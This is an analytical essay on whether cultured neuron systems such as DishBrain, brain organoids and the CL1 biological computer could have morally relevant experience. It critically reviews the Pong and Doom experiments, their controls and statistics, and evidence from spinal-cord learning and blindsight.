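# Whether cultured neurons such as DishBrain could have morally relevant experience, and which neural structures this depends on

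## What is being asked, and what a neuron culture is

DishBrain is a layer of living brain cells on an electrode chip, connected to a simulation of Pong, the early video game in which a paddle returns a ball. Electrical pulses from the chip tell the cells where the ball is, and the paddle moves according to how the cells fire. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reported that the cultures, some of mouse cells and some of human cells, hit the ball more often as a session went on. The press release, Science in Public's *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, gave the number of cells as 800,000. In it, Adeel Razi of the research team described a task in which the cells "exhibit sentience".

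Kagan and colleagues meant much less by that than most people would, since most people would take it to mean that the cells can feel. Still, their cells are the kind that make up brains, including human brains, and companies now sell similar devices as biological computers, in which living neurons take part in a computation. Whether such a culture could feel anything is therefore a practical question as well as a philosophical one. The answer depends on what feeling requires of a nervous system, which neuroscientists disagree about.

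### Responding, learning, experiencing, suffering

Public discussion of DishBrain tends to confuse four questions: whether the cells respond to what happens on the chip, whether they learn, whether they experience anything, and whether any such experience would feel good or bad.

It is easy to show that a system responds to its surroundings, but this proves little about whether it has experiences. A thermostat responds to temperature, and bacteria swim towards some chemicals and away from others. Kagan and colleagues used "sentience" in roughly this sense, to mean being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In *The Edge of Sentience*, a philosophical study of beings whose capacity to feel is in doubt, Birch (2024) objects that this use trivialises the word.

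A system learns when its responses change with its past, usually in a way that improves some result. Controls and statistics can settle whether a culture does this. But a short computer program can also learn Pong, and hardly anyone thinks the program feels anything when it misses the ball. Birch counts sophisticated kinds of learning as evidence of sentience in animals, along with attention, working memory and planning. Simple improvement at a task is much weaker evidence, and linking it to experience at all requires a further argument.

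Experience, or phenomenal consciousness, is harder to define. The usual definition, from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that a creature has experience if there is something it is like, from the inside, to be that creature. Birch gives the example of a child chasing a ball across a field. Physics can describe both trajectories, but only the child sees the grass and feels out of breath. Experience in this sense does not require intelligence, self-awareness or the ability to reflect. Some activity in a living brain also occurs without being experienced. A person picking up a cup does not feel the continual small corrections to their grip, or the release of hormones from the pituitary gland, although neurons control both. All the activity in a dish of neurons could likewise occur without experience.

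The last of the four questions concerns valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. Sentience, as now standardly defined in animal ethics, is the capacity for experiences with valence. Some writers use the word more broadly for any capacity for experience, and the difference matters because experience without valence is at least conceivable. According to Birch, the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nerve nets had a contentless sort of feeling, like static on a television screen. A neuron culture with only this feeling would have experience, but nothing would feel bad to it.

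### Why valence matters most

Pain shows why valence matters most ethically. Pain has a sensory side, which locates an injury, and an affective side, which makes it awful. A drug that removed the awfulness could be a very good painkiller even if patients could still locate the injury, but a drug that removed only their sense of location would be a poor one. Birch makes a similar point about arousal, which ranges from drowsy to alert. A drug that made someone in agony drowsy would help a little, but one that turned the agony into equally intense pleasure would transform medicine.

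Moral theories with little else in common agree that experiences matter morally when they feel good or bad. For classical utilitarians, pleasure and suffering are what make outcomes good or bad. Christine Korsgaard, who builds on Kant, holds that animals have claims on others because they value things through experiences that feel good or bad. Martha Nussbaum ties justice to creatures that feel drawn to some things and averse to others. Under all three views, a culture that could suffer would have moral status. It would matter for its own sake, so harming it would count against an experiment even if no person minded.

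There is less agreement about what valence is. Birch sets out three accounts. The first holds that pleasantness and unpleasantness are raw qualities of experience. The second holds that a valenced state represents something as good or bad for the creature, without using concepts. The third treats valence as a kind of command, roughly "more of this" or "less of this", directed at the experience itself. Which account is right affects what one should look for in a neuron culture. If valence represents value, it can be unconscious, so a system could register something as bad without feeling anything. The raw-quality account rules out unconscious valence, so a state that merely drove cells away from a stimulus would only imitate valence. On either account, a process that works like an aversion does not establish that anything feels unpleasant.

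Some philosophers hold that experience alone confers moral status, with or without valence. Their standard example is a Vulcan, a creature with perceptions, thoughts and goals but no capacity for pleasure or displeasure. Killing one for convenience seems wrong. Opponents reply that if nothing ever feels good or bad to a creature, it is hard to explain why its consciousness should matter morally. *Organoid Ethical Typology* (Gaillard, Pence and Botbol‐Baum, 2025) leaves room for both views, stating that either sentience or consciousness would give laboratory-grown neural tissue a certain moral status. The dispute probably matters less for a neuron culture than for a Vulcan. A Vulcan has projects that death would cut short, which may be part of why killing it seems wrong. A faint experience without valence in a neuron culture would involve no projects, and on either view a system without valence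 cannot suffer.

### What is in the dish

For the mouse cultures, Kagan and colleagues dissected the cortex, the outer sheet of the brain, from embryos about fifteen days old, separated it into single cells and spread roughly 800,000 of them on each chip. They grew the human cultures from skin cells that had been turned back into stem cells, immature cells that can develop into any type of tissue. The biologist Shinya Yamanaka found a way to do this with mature cells about twenty years ago. Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* recounts that laboratories then no longer had to depend on embryos for human stem cells.

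The DishBrain team turned stem cells from the foreskins of newborn boys into neurons by two methods. In the slower one, two chemicals block signals that would steer the cells towards other tissues, and a growth factor then promotes their development into forebrain cells. After about a month the team moved a million of them to each chip, and widespread firing appeared around day 80. The quicker method uses a virus to insert a gene, NGN2, which makes a stem cell develop directly into a neuron. The team combined 100,000 of these neurons with 25,000 astrocytes, support cells that keep neurons healthy over the long term, and typically saw activity between days 14 and 24.

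A neuron receives signals through branching dendrites and sends them along a fibre called the axon. The signal is a spike, or action potential, a swing in the voltage across the cell's membrane that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down the axon. The axon usually meets another cell at a synapse, a tiny gap into which the spike releases a chemical. Depending on the synapse, the chemical makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses also strengthen and weaken with activity, which most neuroscientists take to be the main physical basis of learning. Neurons in a dish do all this without prompting. They grow fibres, form synapses and begin to fire, often in synchronised bursts. The electrodes underneath detect the spikes as small changes in voltage and can trigger new ones with an electrical pulse.

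The cells in a flat culture settle at random, with no overall plan. DishBrain's makers designated some regions of the chip as "sensory" and others as "motor", but the neurons on them do not differ anatomically.

A neural organoid is a more structured, three-dimensional clump of tissue that grows from stem cells and organises itself to resemble part of a developing brain. Gaillard and colleagues distinguish organoids from simple aggregates, which are balls of cells without the layout of any organ. By that standard DishBrain is not an organoid, although Birch discusses it as organoid research. Organoids grow to at most about four millimetres across, because oxygen cannot reach much deeper and cells at the centre die. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, 2024) lists other shortcomings: immature cells, no blood vessels, no properly organised cortical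 layers, and none of the connections that link the parts of a whole brain. Researchers can use a timed sequence of chemicals to steer an organoid towards a particular brain region, such as the forebrain or midbrain, but they do not always get the tissue they wanted. Annie Kathuria of Johns Hopkins University told Undark that she once tried to grow another type of nerve-cell cluster and got brainstem organoids instead.

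An assembloid consists of several organoids that have fused and grown connections with one another. Kathuria's group reported one in July 2025 that joined a brainstem organoid to other kinds of organoid. It was about the size of a small blueberry, and she regards it as a rudimentary model of a fetal brain.

Researchers cut slices of adult brain, usually a fraction of a millimetre thick, from an animal's brain or from tissue that a surgeon has removed from a patient, and keep them alive in oxygenated fluid. A slice's circuits are mature because they developed in a living body with senses, but cutting the slice severs most of their long-distance connections. An organoid's neurons, by contrast, have never been part of a whole brain.

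### How many neurons, and why the number settles little

| System | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Nematode worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 neurons |
| Fruit fly, adult brain | 140,000 neurons |
| DishBrain, mouse cells | 800,000 cells placed on each chip |
| DishBrain, human cells | 125,000 or 1 million cells, depending on the recipe |
| Honeybee brain | 1 million neurons |
| Mouse brain | 68 million neurons, 14 million of them in the cortex |
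| Human brain | 86 billion neurons |

The DishBrain figures are only a rough guide to the number of working neurons, because they count cells at the start, and some cells from an embryo's cortex are not working neurons, even among those that survive on the chip. Still, most of the cultures began with several times as many cells as a fly has neurons, and about as many as a bee has.

Neuron count alone does not show that these cultures are as likely as a bee to feel something. A bee's neurons form specialised circuits that take in sights and smells, compare them with memories and control its flight. Kagan and colleagues describe the architecture of their single layer of neurons as "incredibly simple" compared with the three-dimensional brains of even small organisms. The human cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons but seems to contribute little to experience, so having many neurons does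 not guarantee experience. Birch thinks the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility in adult insects, despite their small brains, and warns against using brain size as a guide.

Some cultures are grown from human cells, but this also does little to settle whether they could have morally relevant experience. The cells' human origin determines their genes and some of their properties, but they are not wired like a human brain and receive no signals from a human body.

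### The parts of the brain

If the arrangement of neurons matters more than their number, we need to know which arrangement matters. Most scientific theories of consciousness assume a brain whose regions do different jobs, and *Neural Organoids* (2026), a paper in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, points out that present organoids fall short of this. Six parts of the brain come up repeatedly in the debate.

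- **Brainstem:** the stalk that joins the spinal cord to the rest of the brain; it keeps breathing and heartbeat going and regulates sleep and waking.
- **Midbrain:** the top of the brainstem; it helps to turn the eyes and body towards events and organises basic defensive reactions.
- **Thalamus:** a paired structure near the centre of the brain that passes most sensory signals to the cortex and exchanges signals with it continuously.
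- **Cortex:** the folded outer sheet, mostly six layers deep in mammals, which handles detailed perception, planning and voluntary movement.
- **Amygdala:** a cluster of nuclei deep in each side of the brain that helps to mark events as threatening or rewarding.
- **Hypothalamus:** a small region below the thalamus that controls hunger, thirst, temperature and many hormones.

DishBrain contains cells from one item on this list, the cortex, without the layers.

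### Enabling and constitutive conditions

Listing the brain parts that a neuron culture lacks does not settle whether it could have experience, because a part can be necessary for experience in a normal brain in two different ways.

A radio playing a song goes silent if its power is cut or its loudspeaker is detached. The power supply is an enabling condition, which only allows the radio to work, whereas the loudspeaker's vibration is constitutive, meaning it is part of what the sound consists in. An investigator cannot tell the two apart from the silence alone. Similarly, the loss of consciousness after damage to some part of the brain does not show that experience takes place there. It helps to vary the part instead of removing it, because changing the loudspeaker's vibration changes the tune, while the same power supply works for any tune.

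Whether the brainstem only enables feeling or is part of it matters a great deal for neuron cultures. If the brainstem contributes only by keeping the cortex in a state in which it can work, something else could do the same job. Cortical cells in a dish might get that support from the fluid around them or from the chip, so the lack of a brainstem would be little evidence that they can't feel. But if brainstem activity is part of what a feeling consists of, a culture of cortical cells lacks one component of feeling, however active the cells are.

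Even if a structure is part of what constitutes experience in humans, other creatures may not need it. Birds lack mammals' six-layered cortex, yet most people who study them accept that they feel, which implies that a differently organised brain can perform the same function. So anyone who argues that a neuron culture has no experience because it lacks a certain structure also has to show that nothing in the culture performs that structure's function.

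## How DishBrain played Pong and what the experiment showed

Kagan and colleagues used electrical pulses to signal the ball's position to the culture, and used the cells' firing to move the paddle. This was not enough to teach the culture Pong, because success in the game would have made no difference to the cells. The researchers therefore also made the stimulation after a hit differ from the stimulation after a miss.

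### From ball to paddle and back

The chip has about 26,000 electrodes in eight square millimetres and can record from 1,024 of them at a time. The culture receives all its information about the ball's position through eight electrodes in the "sensory" area. Which of the eight is pulsing depends on how high the ball is relative to the paddle (place coding). The pulse rate rises steadily from four a second when the ball is at the far wall to 40 a second when it reaches the paddle's side (rate coding).

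The two "motor" regions lie elsewhere on the chip. Every hundredth of a second, software counts the spikes in each. The paddle moves up if one region is more active and down if the other is. Few cultures fire equally in both regions, and the imbalance would drive the paddle to one edge and hold it there, so the team scaled each region's activity towards a common target.

A stimulating pulse also creates a voltage that can register as a spike on the recording electrodes. If the software counted these false spikes, a chip could appear to play without any help from neurons. The team's early filter proved unreliable in pilot tests, so they replaced it with one that ignores all motor readings whenever the system sends a pulse.

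When the paddle hits the ball, all eight sensory electrodes pulse together at 100 hertz (pulses per second) for a tenth of a second, the same way every time, and the game carries on. When the paddle misses, the culture receives four seconds of pulses at 5 hertz, at random times on random electrodes. These pulses are 150 millivolts, twice the strength of the ball signal, and the team expected them to make neurons fire whatever state the cells were in. After four seconds without stimulation, the ball starts again in a random direction.

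Kagan and colleagues predicted that the cultures would change their firing to avoid the unpredictable pulses. They based this prediction on the free energy principle, the theory that living systems act to keep their input predictable.

Each session lasted 20 minutes. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 69 rallies per session, each running from the start of play to the next miss. The random pulses and the pause after each miss took eight seconds in total, so they would take up about nine minutes of an average session.

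### How much the cultures improved

A paddle that moves at random still hits the ball fairly often, so the team compared the cultures' scores with three controls. The first was a chip containing only the liquid that cells grow in, where electrical noise moved the paddle. The second was a living culture at rest, which moved the paddle but received no stimulation. The third was a computer simulation in which random numbers moved the paddle. The main comparison covered 399 sessions, and the main measure was the average number of hits per rally.

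| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Hits per rally, first 5 minutes | Hits per rally, last 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cells (11 cultures) | 138 | 0.674 | 1.129 |
| Mouse cells (9 cultures) | 101 | 0.780 | 1.020 |
| Medium only (6 chips) | 80 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| Cultures at rest (20 cultures) | 42 | 0.765 | 0.815 |
| Computer simulation | 38 | 0.832 | 0.801 |

Only the two groups of cultures that received the game signals improved significantly, and both finished above all three controls. The difference in play was small. In the last 15 minutes, human cultures got about one more hit in every four rallies than chips with no cells, and mouse cultures got about one more in every seven.

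These differences look larger when measured by Hedges' *g*, a common statistic that divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Kagan and colleagues report 0.83 for human cells and 0.55 for mouse cells, compared with chips containing only culture medium. But *g* measures how clearly two groups' scores separate, so a group can differ clearly from random noise and still play badly.

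Other measures gave similar results. Human cultures missed the ball at the first attempt in 54.5% of rallies early in the session and 48.2% later on. Their share of long rallies, with more than three hits, rose from 4.4% to 10.6%. The later figure was not statistically significantly different from the 9.3% for medium-only chips in the same period, but the mouse cultures' 12.2% was significantly higher.

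The task was also very easy. The blog post *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* points out that a player only needs to move up when an "above" electrode pulses and down when a "below" electrode does. Since the paddle appears to move faster than the ball, a player following this rule might never let the ball past, but the cultures hit it only about once before missing.

Stimulation probably did not raise the score just by making the paddle move more. The simulated paddle travelled about 50% further than the cultures' paddles but performed no better than the other controls.

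### The poor start of the human cultures

The human cultures began well below chance. Their early score of 0.674 was significantly lower than the scores of the simulation and of chips containing only medium and no cells, but not significantly lower than that of the resting cultures. Nearly half of their later improvement only brought them level with the cell-free chips.

Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells controlled the paddle badly at first, or were perhaps exploring. A more mundane explanation is that the start of stimulation may have disturbed the cultures' firing in a way that tended to move the paddle away from the ball, and this disturbance may then have worn off. The score would then have risen even if the cells had learned nothing.

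However, a culture recovering from a disturbance should return to chance and stay there, whereas the human cultures rose above it. The mouse cultures are stronger evidence of learning, because their early score did not differ significantly from that of any control and they also finished above all three. So the claim that the cultures learned still holds, but it depends on their final scores. The 68% rise in the human score makes the learning look greater than it was.

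The human cultures' poor start also weakens the suggestion that human neurons learn better than mouse neurons. About half of the difference in gains comes from the lower human starting point. In the last 15 minutes, the human cultures made 0.11 more hits per rally than the mouse cultures, a barely significant difference (p = 0.046). The main text describes the human cells as significantly worse than the mouse cells at the start, but the supplement gives p = 0.08 for that comparison, which is not significant by the team's own standard.

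The very small p values elsewhere in the results also warrant some caution. The 239 sessions of play came from 20 cultures, but the statistical tests treated each session as independent. Sessions with the same culture are likely to resemble one another, so the tests understate the uncertainty. The investigators did not randomise the experiments and knew which condition they were running. They argued that their controlled set-up ruled out experimenter bias, and they hid the conditions where possible before the final analysis.

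A replication by another laboratory would be stronger evidence than a smaller p value. Khajehnejad and colleagues belong largely to the original team and used the same system, so their study is not an independent replication. They found that correlations between recording sites changed over the course of a game but not during rest, which supports the view that play reorganised the network. They also reported that the cultures beat three standard machine-learning algorithms when the algorithms had only 70 rallies of practice, far less than they normally need. This comparison therefore concerns how quickly the cultures learn from limited experience rather than how well they play.

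### What the feedback contributed

The main comparison does not show why the cultures improved. They may have learned from the consequences of hits and misses, or perhaps any regular signal about the ball would have had the same effect. To find out, the team ran another 486 sessions over three days, using three versions of the game.

In the standard version, cultures received the predictable pulse after a hit and the random pulses after a miss. In the "silent" version, they received no pulses after a hit. After a miss, all stimulation stopped for a period, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. In the "no-feedback" version, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle after a miss and play continued without interruption. The cultures still received the signal about the ball's position, and the software still recorded hits and misses.

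The team measured how far each group's rally length exceeded its level at rest. In the last 15 minutes, the gain was 43.4% with standard feedback, 21.4% with silent feedback and 8.2% with none. Only the standard group improved significantly over the session. Signals about the ball's position produced little gain unless the stimulation also changed after a miss.

The 43.4% figure makes the result look stronger than it is, though. On the same measure, chips covered with kidney cells, which do not fire, scored 18.7% above rest, and medium-only chips scored 14.4% above it, but neither could have learned anything. Resting cultures seem to be a weak baseline, as they also scored below the medium-only chips in the main comparison. The standard cultures scored about 25 percentage points above the kidney cells, and the silent cultures scored only slightly above the kidney cells.

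It also remains uncertain what the cultures were responding to. The three versions differed in whether feedback depended on the culture's behaviour, but also in the amount and kind of stimulation. Four seconds of strong random pulses might change a network's firing whether or not they follow a miss. The experiment had no yoked control, which would pair each playing culture with a second one that received the same pulses at the same times, regardless of what the second culture did. If only the first culture improved, the link between action and consequence would have to be responsible. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the stimulation differed between conditions, and they propose future tests with stimulation unconnected to the game.

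The team found no robust improvement from one session to the next, and the cultures appeared to start again each time. The researchers attributed this to their choice of cortical cells, which they describe as not specialised for long-term memory.

Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, probably gave the fairest description of the experiment in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022). She considered the work robust and interesting but unsurprising, because networks of neurons in the brain also adapt to their input. In her view, the dish displayed "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". Scientific American notes that the neuroengineer Steve Potter and his colleagues had already reported learning and goal-directed behaviour in cultured rat neurons in 2008, using dishes with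 dozens of electrodes where DishBrain has thousands.

### The dispute over "sentience" and "intelligence"

Much of the reaction to the experiment concerned the paper's title. The neurology blog post *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022) accepted that the network had learned but rejected the word "sentience", arguing that a flat network of neurons was not thinking or feeling anything. In March 2023 *Neuron*, the journal that had published the experiment, printed *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter by thirty researchers, most of them neuroscientists.

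The DishBrain team replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). By their account, the letter's criticisms were that they had oversold their results to create media interest, used terms without support, and left out earlier work. They also mention a concern in the letter that misunderstandings could drive the ethical debate.

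They said in their defence that they had meant "sentience" in a narrow technical sense, which the published paper defined. The theory they work with uses other psychological words in this way: "surprise" is a measure of how improbable an input is, and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They also pointed out that earlier researchers had collected at least 71 definitions of "intelligence", and said that their own use agreed with many of them. They accepted that some relevant citations were missing, which they blamed on space limits, and suggested that papers in the field should include glossaries.

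The reply clarifies what the team meant by "sentience", but it is less convincing as a defence of choosing that word. A technical definition in the body of a paper does little for readers who see only the title. The reply also presents the clear definition as something added during revision, but "sentience" was already in the title of the preprint by Kagan and colleagues in December 2021. Agreement with many of 71 definitions is not much of a test either, since some of them are bound to be undemanding. Two of the authors also worked for Cortical Labs, the start-up developing the technology, and had an interest in related patents. That does not show any intention to exaggerate, but it gives outsiders a reason to want modest language.

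The exchange over the word "sentient" matters less to whether DishBrain could feel anything than its tone suggests. As the team uses the word, it adds nothing to the finding that the cultures adapted, and rejecting it doesn't show that they lacked experience. To show that, we need to know whether this kind of learning ever happens without experience.

### Learning in a severed spinal cord

There is good evidence that an animal's spinal cord can learn without the brain taking part. In experiments published in 1998, James Grau and colleagues cut through rats' spinal cords in the upper back, so that signals from the hind legs could no longer reach the brain. They attached a wire to one hind paw. Whenever the leg hung down, the wire touched a salt solution and completed a circuit that shocked the leg until it bent. Over about half an hour, the rats held the leg up for longer and longer, and so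 received less shock.

Grau's team paired each of these rats with a yoked partner, a control that the DishBrain experiment lacked. The partner also had a severed cord and received the same shocks at the same times, regardless of its own leg's position. The yoked rats did not learn to keep the leg up, even when the researchers later let leg position determine the shocks. The link between position and shock must therefore have made the difference. This is instrumental learning, in which behaviour changes because of its consequences, and the evidence for it is better in the severed cord than in DishBrain.

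In both DishBrain and the severed spinal cord, neurons cut off from any working brain sit in a closed loop, and within minutes their activity changes in a way that reduces a certain kind of stimulation. People whose spinal cords have been completely severed do not feel a pinprick on the foot, even if the leg jerks away from it. If the cord can do this much without anyone feeling anything, DishBrain's improvement at Pong is poor evidence that it felt anything.

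The argument's weak point is the word "anyone". Patients can report only what reaches the brain. If the lower part of the cord had some dim experience of its own, the patient would not know about it, and the cord would have no way to report it. This possibility was once seriously debated. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger observed that a decapitated frog will wipe acid off its skin, and will try the other leg if it can't use the usual one. He concluded that the spinal cord was conscious. The philosopher Hermann Lotze answered that such movements could be the mechanical remains of habits the frog acquired while it still had a brain. Most scientists since have sided with Lotze. It is hard to believe that every complete spinal injury creates a second subject below the wound, and nothing about the cord's behaviour requires one. But this is a judgement of plausibility, which no experiment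 has directly established.

DishBrain also differs from the spinal cord in its type of tissue. The cord contains inherited circuits for reflexes and walking, and few theories of consciousness give it a role in producing experience. DishBrain's neurons are of the cortical type, and many theories do give the cortex such a role. The comparison with the cord therefore undermines the inference from learning to experience, but Grau's findings are compatible with the view that cortical tissue might have experiences for reasons other than learning.

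### Blindsight

Blindsight partly meets this last point, because it occurs in people who have a largely intact cortex and can say what they experience. It follows damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who had lost part of this area to surgery and reported seeing nothing in much of the left half of his field of view. When the researchers urged him to guess, he could point to lights in the blind area and tell an X from an O far more often than chance, and he was surprised to learn how well he had done.

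People with such damage can also learn from things they do not report seeing. In 2003, Alfons Hamm and colleagues reported on a man blinded by damage to the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. They repeatedly showed him a visual cue followed by an electric shock. He began to startle more strongly when the cue was present, although he said he could not see it.

DishBrain's task was much like D.B.'s. The software moved the paddle up or down according to which motor region was more active, so the culture was in effect making a forced guess every hundredth of a second. If a person can guess correctly about something they don't see, then a paddle being in the right place slightly more often than chance gives us no reason to suppose that the culture saw the ball.

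But the comparison does not apply to the culture as a whole. D.B. was awake and had many other experiences, and Hamm's patient felt the shocks even though he did not see the cue. Blindsight shows that a particular signal can guide behaviour, and even support learning, without being experienced, but not that a system can do these things while experiencing nothing at all. The spinal cord is better evidence on that question.

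Some researchers also doubt that blindsight is unconscious. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that patients have faint, degraded visual experiences but are cautious about calling them seeing. Some patients do report a vague sense that something has moved. If Phillips is right, blindsight is much weaker evidence that learning can happen without experience. The case against attributing experience to DishBrain would then depend more on learning in the spinal cord and on the fact that simple computer programs can also learn Pong.

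Some types of learning may still be evidence of experience. In a 1998 study, Robert Clark and Larry Squire played volunteers a tone followed by a puff of air to the eye. If the tone lasted until the puff arrived, people learned to blink in advance whether or not they had noticed the connection. If a short silence separated the two, only people who could describe the connection learned to do so. Later researchers have disputed how firm this pattern is, but it suggests that learning across a gap may be more closely tied to awareness. DishBrain's task had no such gap, since the signal about the ball continued until the hit or miss and the feedback followed immediately. A culture that learned across a gap would be more interesting evidence of experience than one that played Pong better.

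## Later biological computers, and how much their neurons do

Since DishBrain, cultured neurons have steered a character through the video game Doom, taken part in a language task and helped to identify Braille letters. Success at these tasks, which sound harder than Pong, doesn't necessarily show that the cultures have become more capable, because most of the newer systems contain much more software that learns. DishBrain's software converted spikes into paddle movements by a simple rule, whereas several later systems use machine-learning programs to choose the stimulation that the cells receive or to decode their firing. Such a program can sometimes do most of the task itself.

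### The CL1 and the present scale of the industry

Cortical Labs, the Melbourne start-up that developed DishBrain, released a commercial device, the CL1, in 2025. It keeps human neurons alive on an electrode chip and lets a customer's program stimulate them and read their spikes. The chip has 59 electrodes, far fewer than DishBrain's, and a batch of neurons lives for up to six months. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) reports that units in a rack cost $20,000 each. Customers who don't own a device can rent access to living neurons through a web browser, using Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud*. Info San Pedro's *Crean una computadora con neuronas humanas vivas que aprendió a jugar Doom* gives the price as $300 a week.

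Reports differ on how many neurons a unit holds. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives about 200,000, and Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* gives about 800,000. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports 16 million in a rack of 20 units, or 800,000 per unit. Both figures are within the range of DishBrain's human cultures.

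According to Nexithon Technologies, 120 units are running in Melbourne and another 20 have been running at the National University of Singapore since August 2026. Together they hold between 28 and 112 million neurons, roughly as many as one mouse brain, but in 140 separate dishes. iDNES.cz's *Firma staví datacentra z živých lidských mozkových buněk. Teoreticky mají spoustu výhod* reports plans to expand the Singapore site to as many as 1,000 units, pending permission. Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak!* reports about 40 owners and paying remote users, with 4,000 people on a waiting list.

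FinalSpark, a competitor, rents out organoids of about 10,000 neurons each. According to Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons*, 34 universities had asked for access and nine institutions had received it. The Biological Computing Co. (2026) instead records how living networks respond to stimulation, looks for principles that could improve AI models, and plans to sell software that runs on conventional chips. A count of biological computers in use would therefore miss some of the living tissue the industry depends on.

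### Where the learning happens

A system of this kind has three parts. An encoder turns the state of the game into electrical pulses, the culture responds to the pulses, and a decoder turns the response into a move. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, write this as a chain of functions. In simplified form, it is

*y* = *d*(*b*(*e*(*x*)))

where *x* is the state of the game, *e* the encoder, *b* the biological culture, *d* the decoder and *y* the resulting move. The score can rise because any of the three has changed. If the engineers hold *e* and *d* fixed, an improvement must come from the culture, apart from luck. If *e* or *d* can learn, the culture may stay exactly as it was while the score goes up. Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026), in *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, make a similar point: when several parts of a system adapt at once, it becomes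 difficult to explain why its performance has improved.

### Doom

Doom is a 1993 shooting game in which the player moves through corridors and fights monsters. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, connected it to a CL1, and the results became public in February 2026. Cole describes the system in *doom-neuron*. The encoder, a neural network, uses the screen image and the distances to nearby walls to choose which electrodes to pulse, how often and how strongly. The decoder multiplies each spike count by a weight and adds up the results to select a move.

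The cells also receive feedback. Events such as kills and armour pickups trigger positive feedback, and events such as damage and wasted ammunition trigger negative feedback, according to *doom neuron*, a documentation page for the project. Scientific American reports that, as in Pong, the cells get predictable signals after good moves and random ones after bad moves.

The rest is ordinary software. According to a note in Cole's code, quoted by R&D World, the CL1 "performs NO computation", because the game and the machine-learning models run on another computer. The note is about the device's own program, so it doesn't show how much the neurons do.

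Cole raised the possibility that the decoder was learning to play. He warned that a more elaborate decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", a program that decides on the action itself, although he thought random spikes from the development software might be the cause. The system in the public video used the simpler decoder described above, which had no constant term and so could not favour one move without spikes. Cole reports that the system learned nothing when he replaced the culture's spikes with zeros or random numbers, and concludes that "the CL1 is doing the learning".

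That conclusion doesn't follow, because the encoder learns too. Suppose the encoder detects a monster on the left and pulses a particular electrode. The neurons beside it fire because the pulse excites them, and the decoder learns that firing at that spot means "turn left". The character turns and the score rises, although the cells have only passed on a signal. Replacing their spikes with zeros would block the signal and ruin the score, but this would not show that the cells had learned to play Doom.

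Cole replies that neurons are not wires, since their responses change with experience. He also says that the reward still improved when he froze the encoder. Freezing the encoder is the right kind of test, but he gives no scores and does not say whether he also froze the decoder. If he did not, the decoder could explain the improvement.

### The 601 runs

Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, tested the controls in Cole's code over 451 episodes of play on a powerful rented processor and 150 on a laptop. He counted how many episodes scored above −600; the lowest possible score was −1,000.

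| Signal to the decoder | Episodes above −600 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 27% | −100 |
| Random numbers | 7% | −330 |
| Zeros | 8% | −380 |

These figures come from the 451 episodes on the rented processor. The character never killed anything in any version, so a better score meant surviving for longer. The results varied a great deal with the random numbers that started each series. There were only 15 such starting points, with about ten episodes from each in each condition, so the evidence is weaker than one might assume from "601 times".

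Buntz acknowledges that the test involved no living neurons and cannot show whether neurons learn. He still takes it to suggest that the system is more than software presented as a biological computer. The test does not support this either, because the "intact" signal in his runs also came from software, so the system outperformed both controls with no cells in it. The same gap in a run with living cells would not establish that the cells had learned anything. Netherton, Deep and colleagues, in *The Wetware Threshold*, nevertheless cite the 601 runs as a sign that the cells contribute.

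### A fairer test

To find out what the cells add, researchers can replace their spikes with another input, retrain the software from scratch, and compare the scores. What this comparison tests depends on the replacement input. Retraining matters because a decoder trained on one culture's spikes will usually fail on any other input, even one that could work equally well after retraining.

| Replacement for the live spikes | What a good score would show |
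|---|---|
| Zeros | The software can do the task without the culture |
| Random spikes | Any activity will do |
| Spikes recorded in an earlier session | Realistic firing will do, even if it is unrelated to the current game |
| A software model that responds to each pulse as the culture did at the start | The culture has to respond, but does not have to learn |

The software model is the most informative control for a system like Cole's, because it keeps the path from encoder to decoder and removes only the culture's ability to change. If the live culture does better than the model over many sessions, that ability is probably contributing.

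Another approach is to interfere with the tissue. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, trained organoids to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. Santa Cruz Works' *UC Santa Cruz Trains a Mini “Brain” to Play Cartpole* reports that the learning depended on normal communication between neurons. This dependence is better evidence of a process inside the tissue than a drop in the score when the spikes are missing. However, performance was back at its starting level after 45 minutes' rest.

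### Reservoir computing

Some designs do not require the tissue to learn. *Reservoir Computing for Fast, Simplified Reinforcement Learning on Memory Tasks* (McKee, 2024) describes a method in which signals pass through a network with fixed connections, and only the decoder at the end learns. The network, or reservoir, helps by mixing the signals in complicated ways and holding traces of earlier ones. It is usually a computer simulation, but *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing* (Ciampi, Iannello and colleagues, 2026) used cultured cortical neurons.

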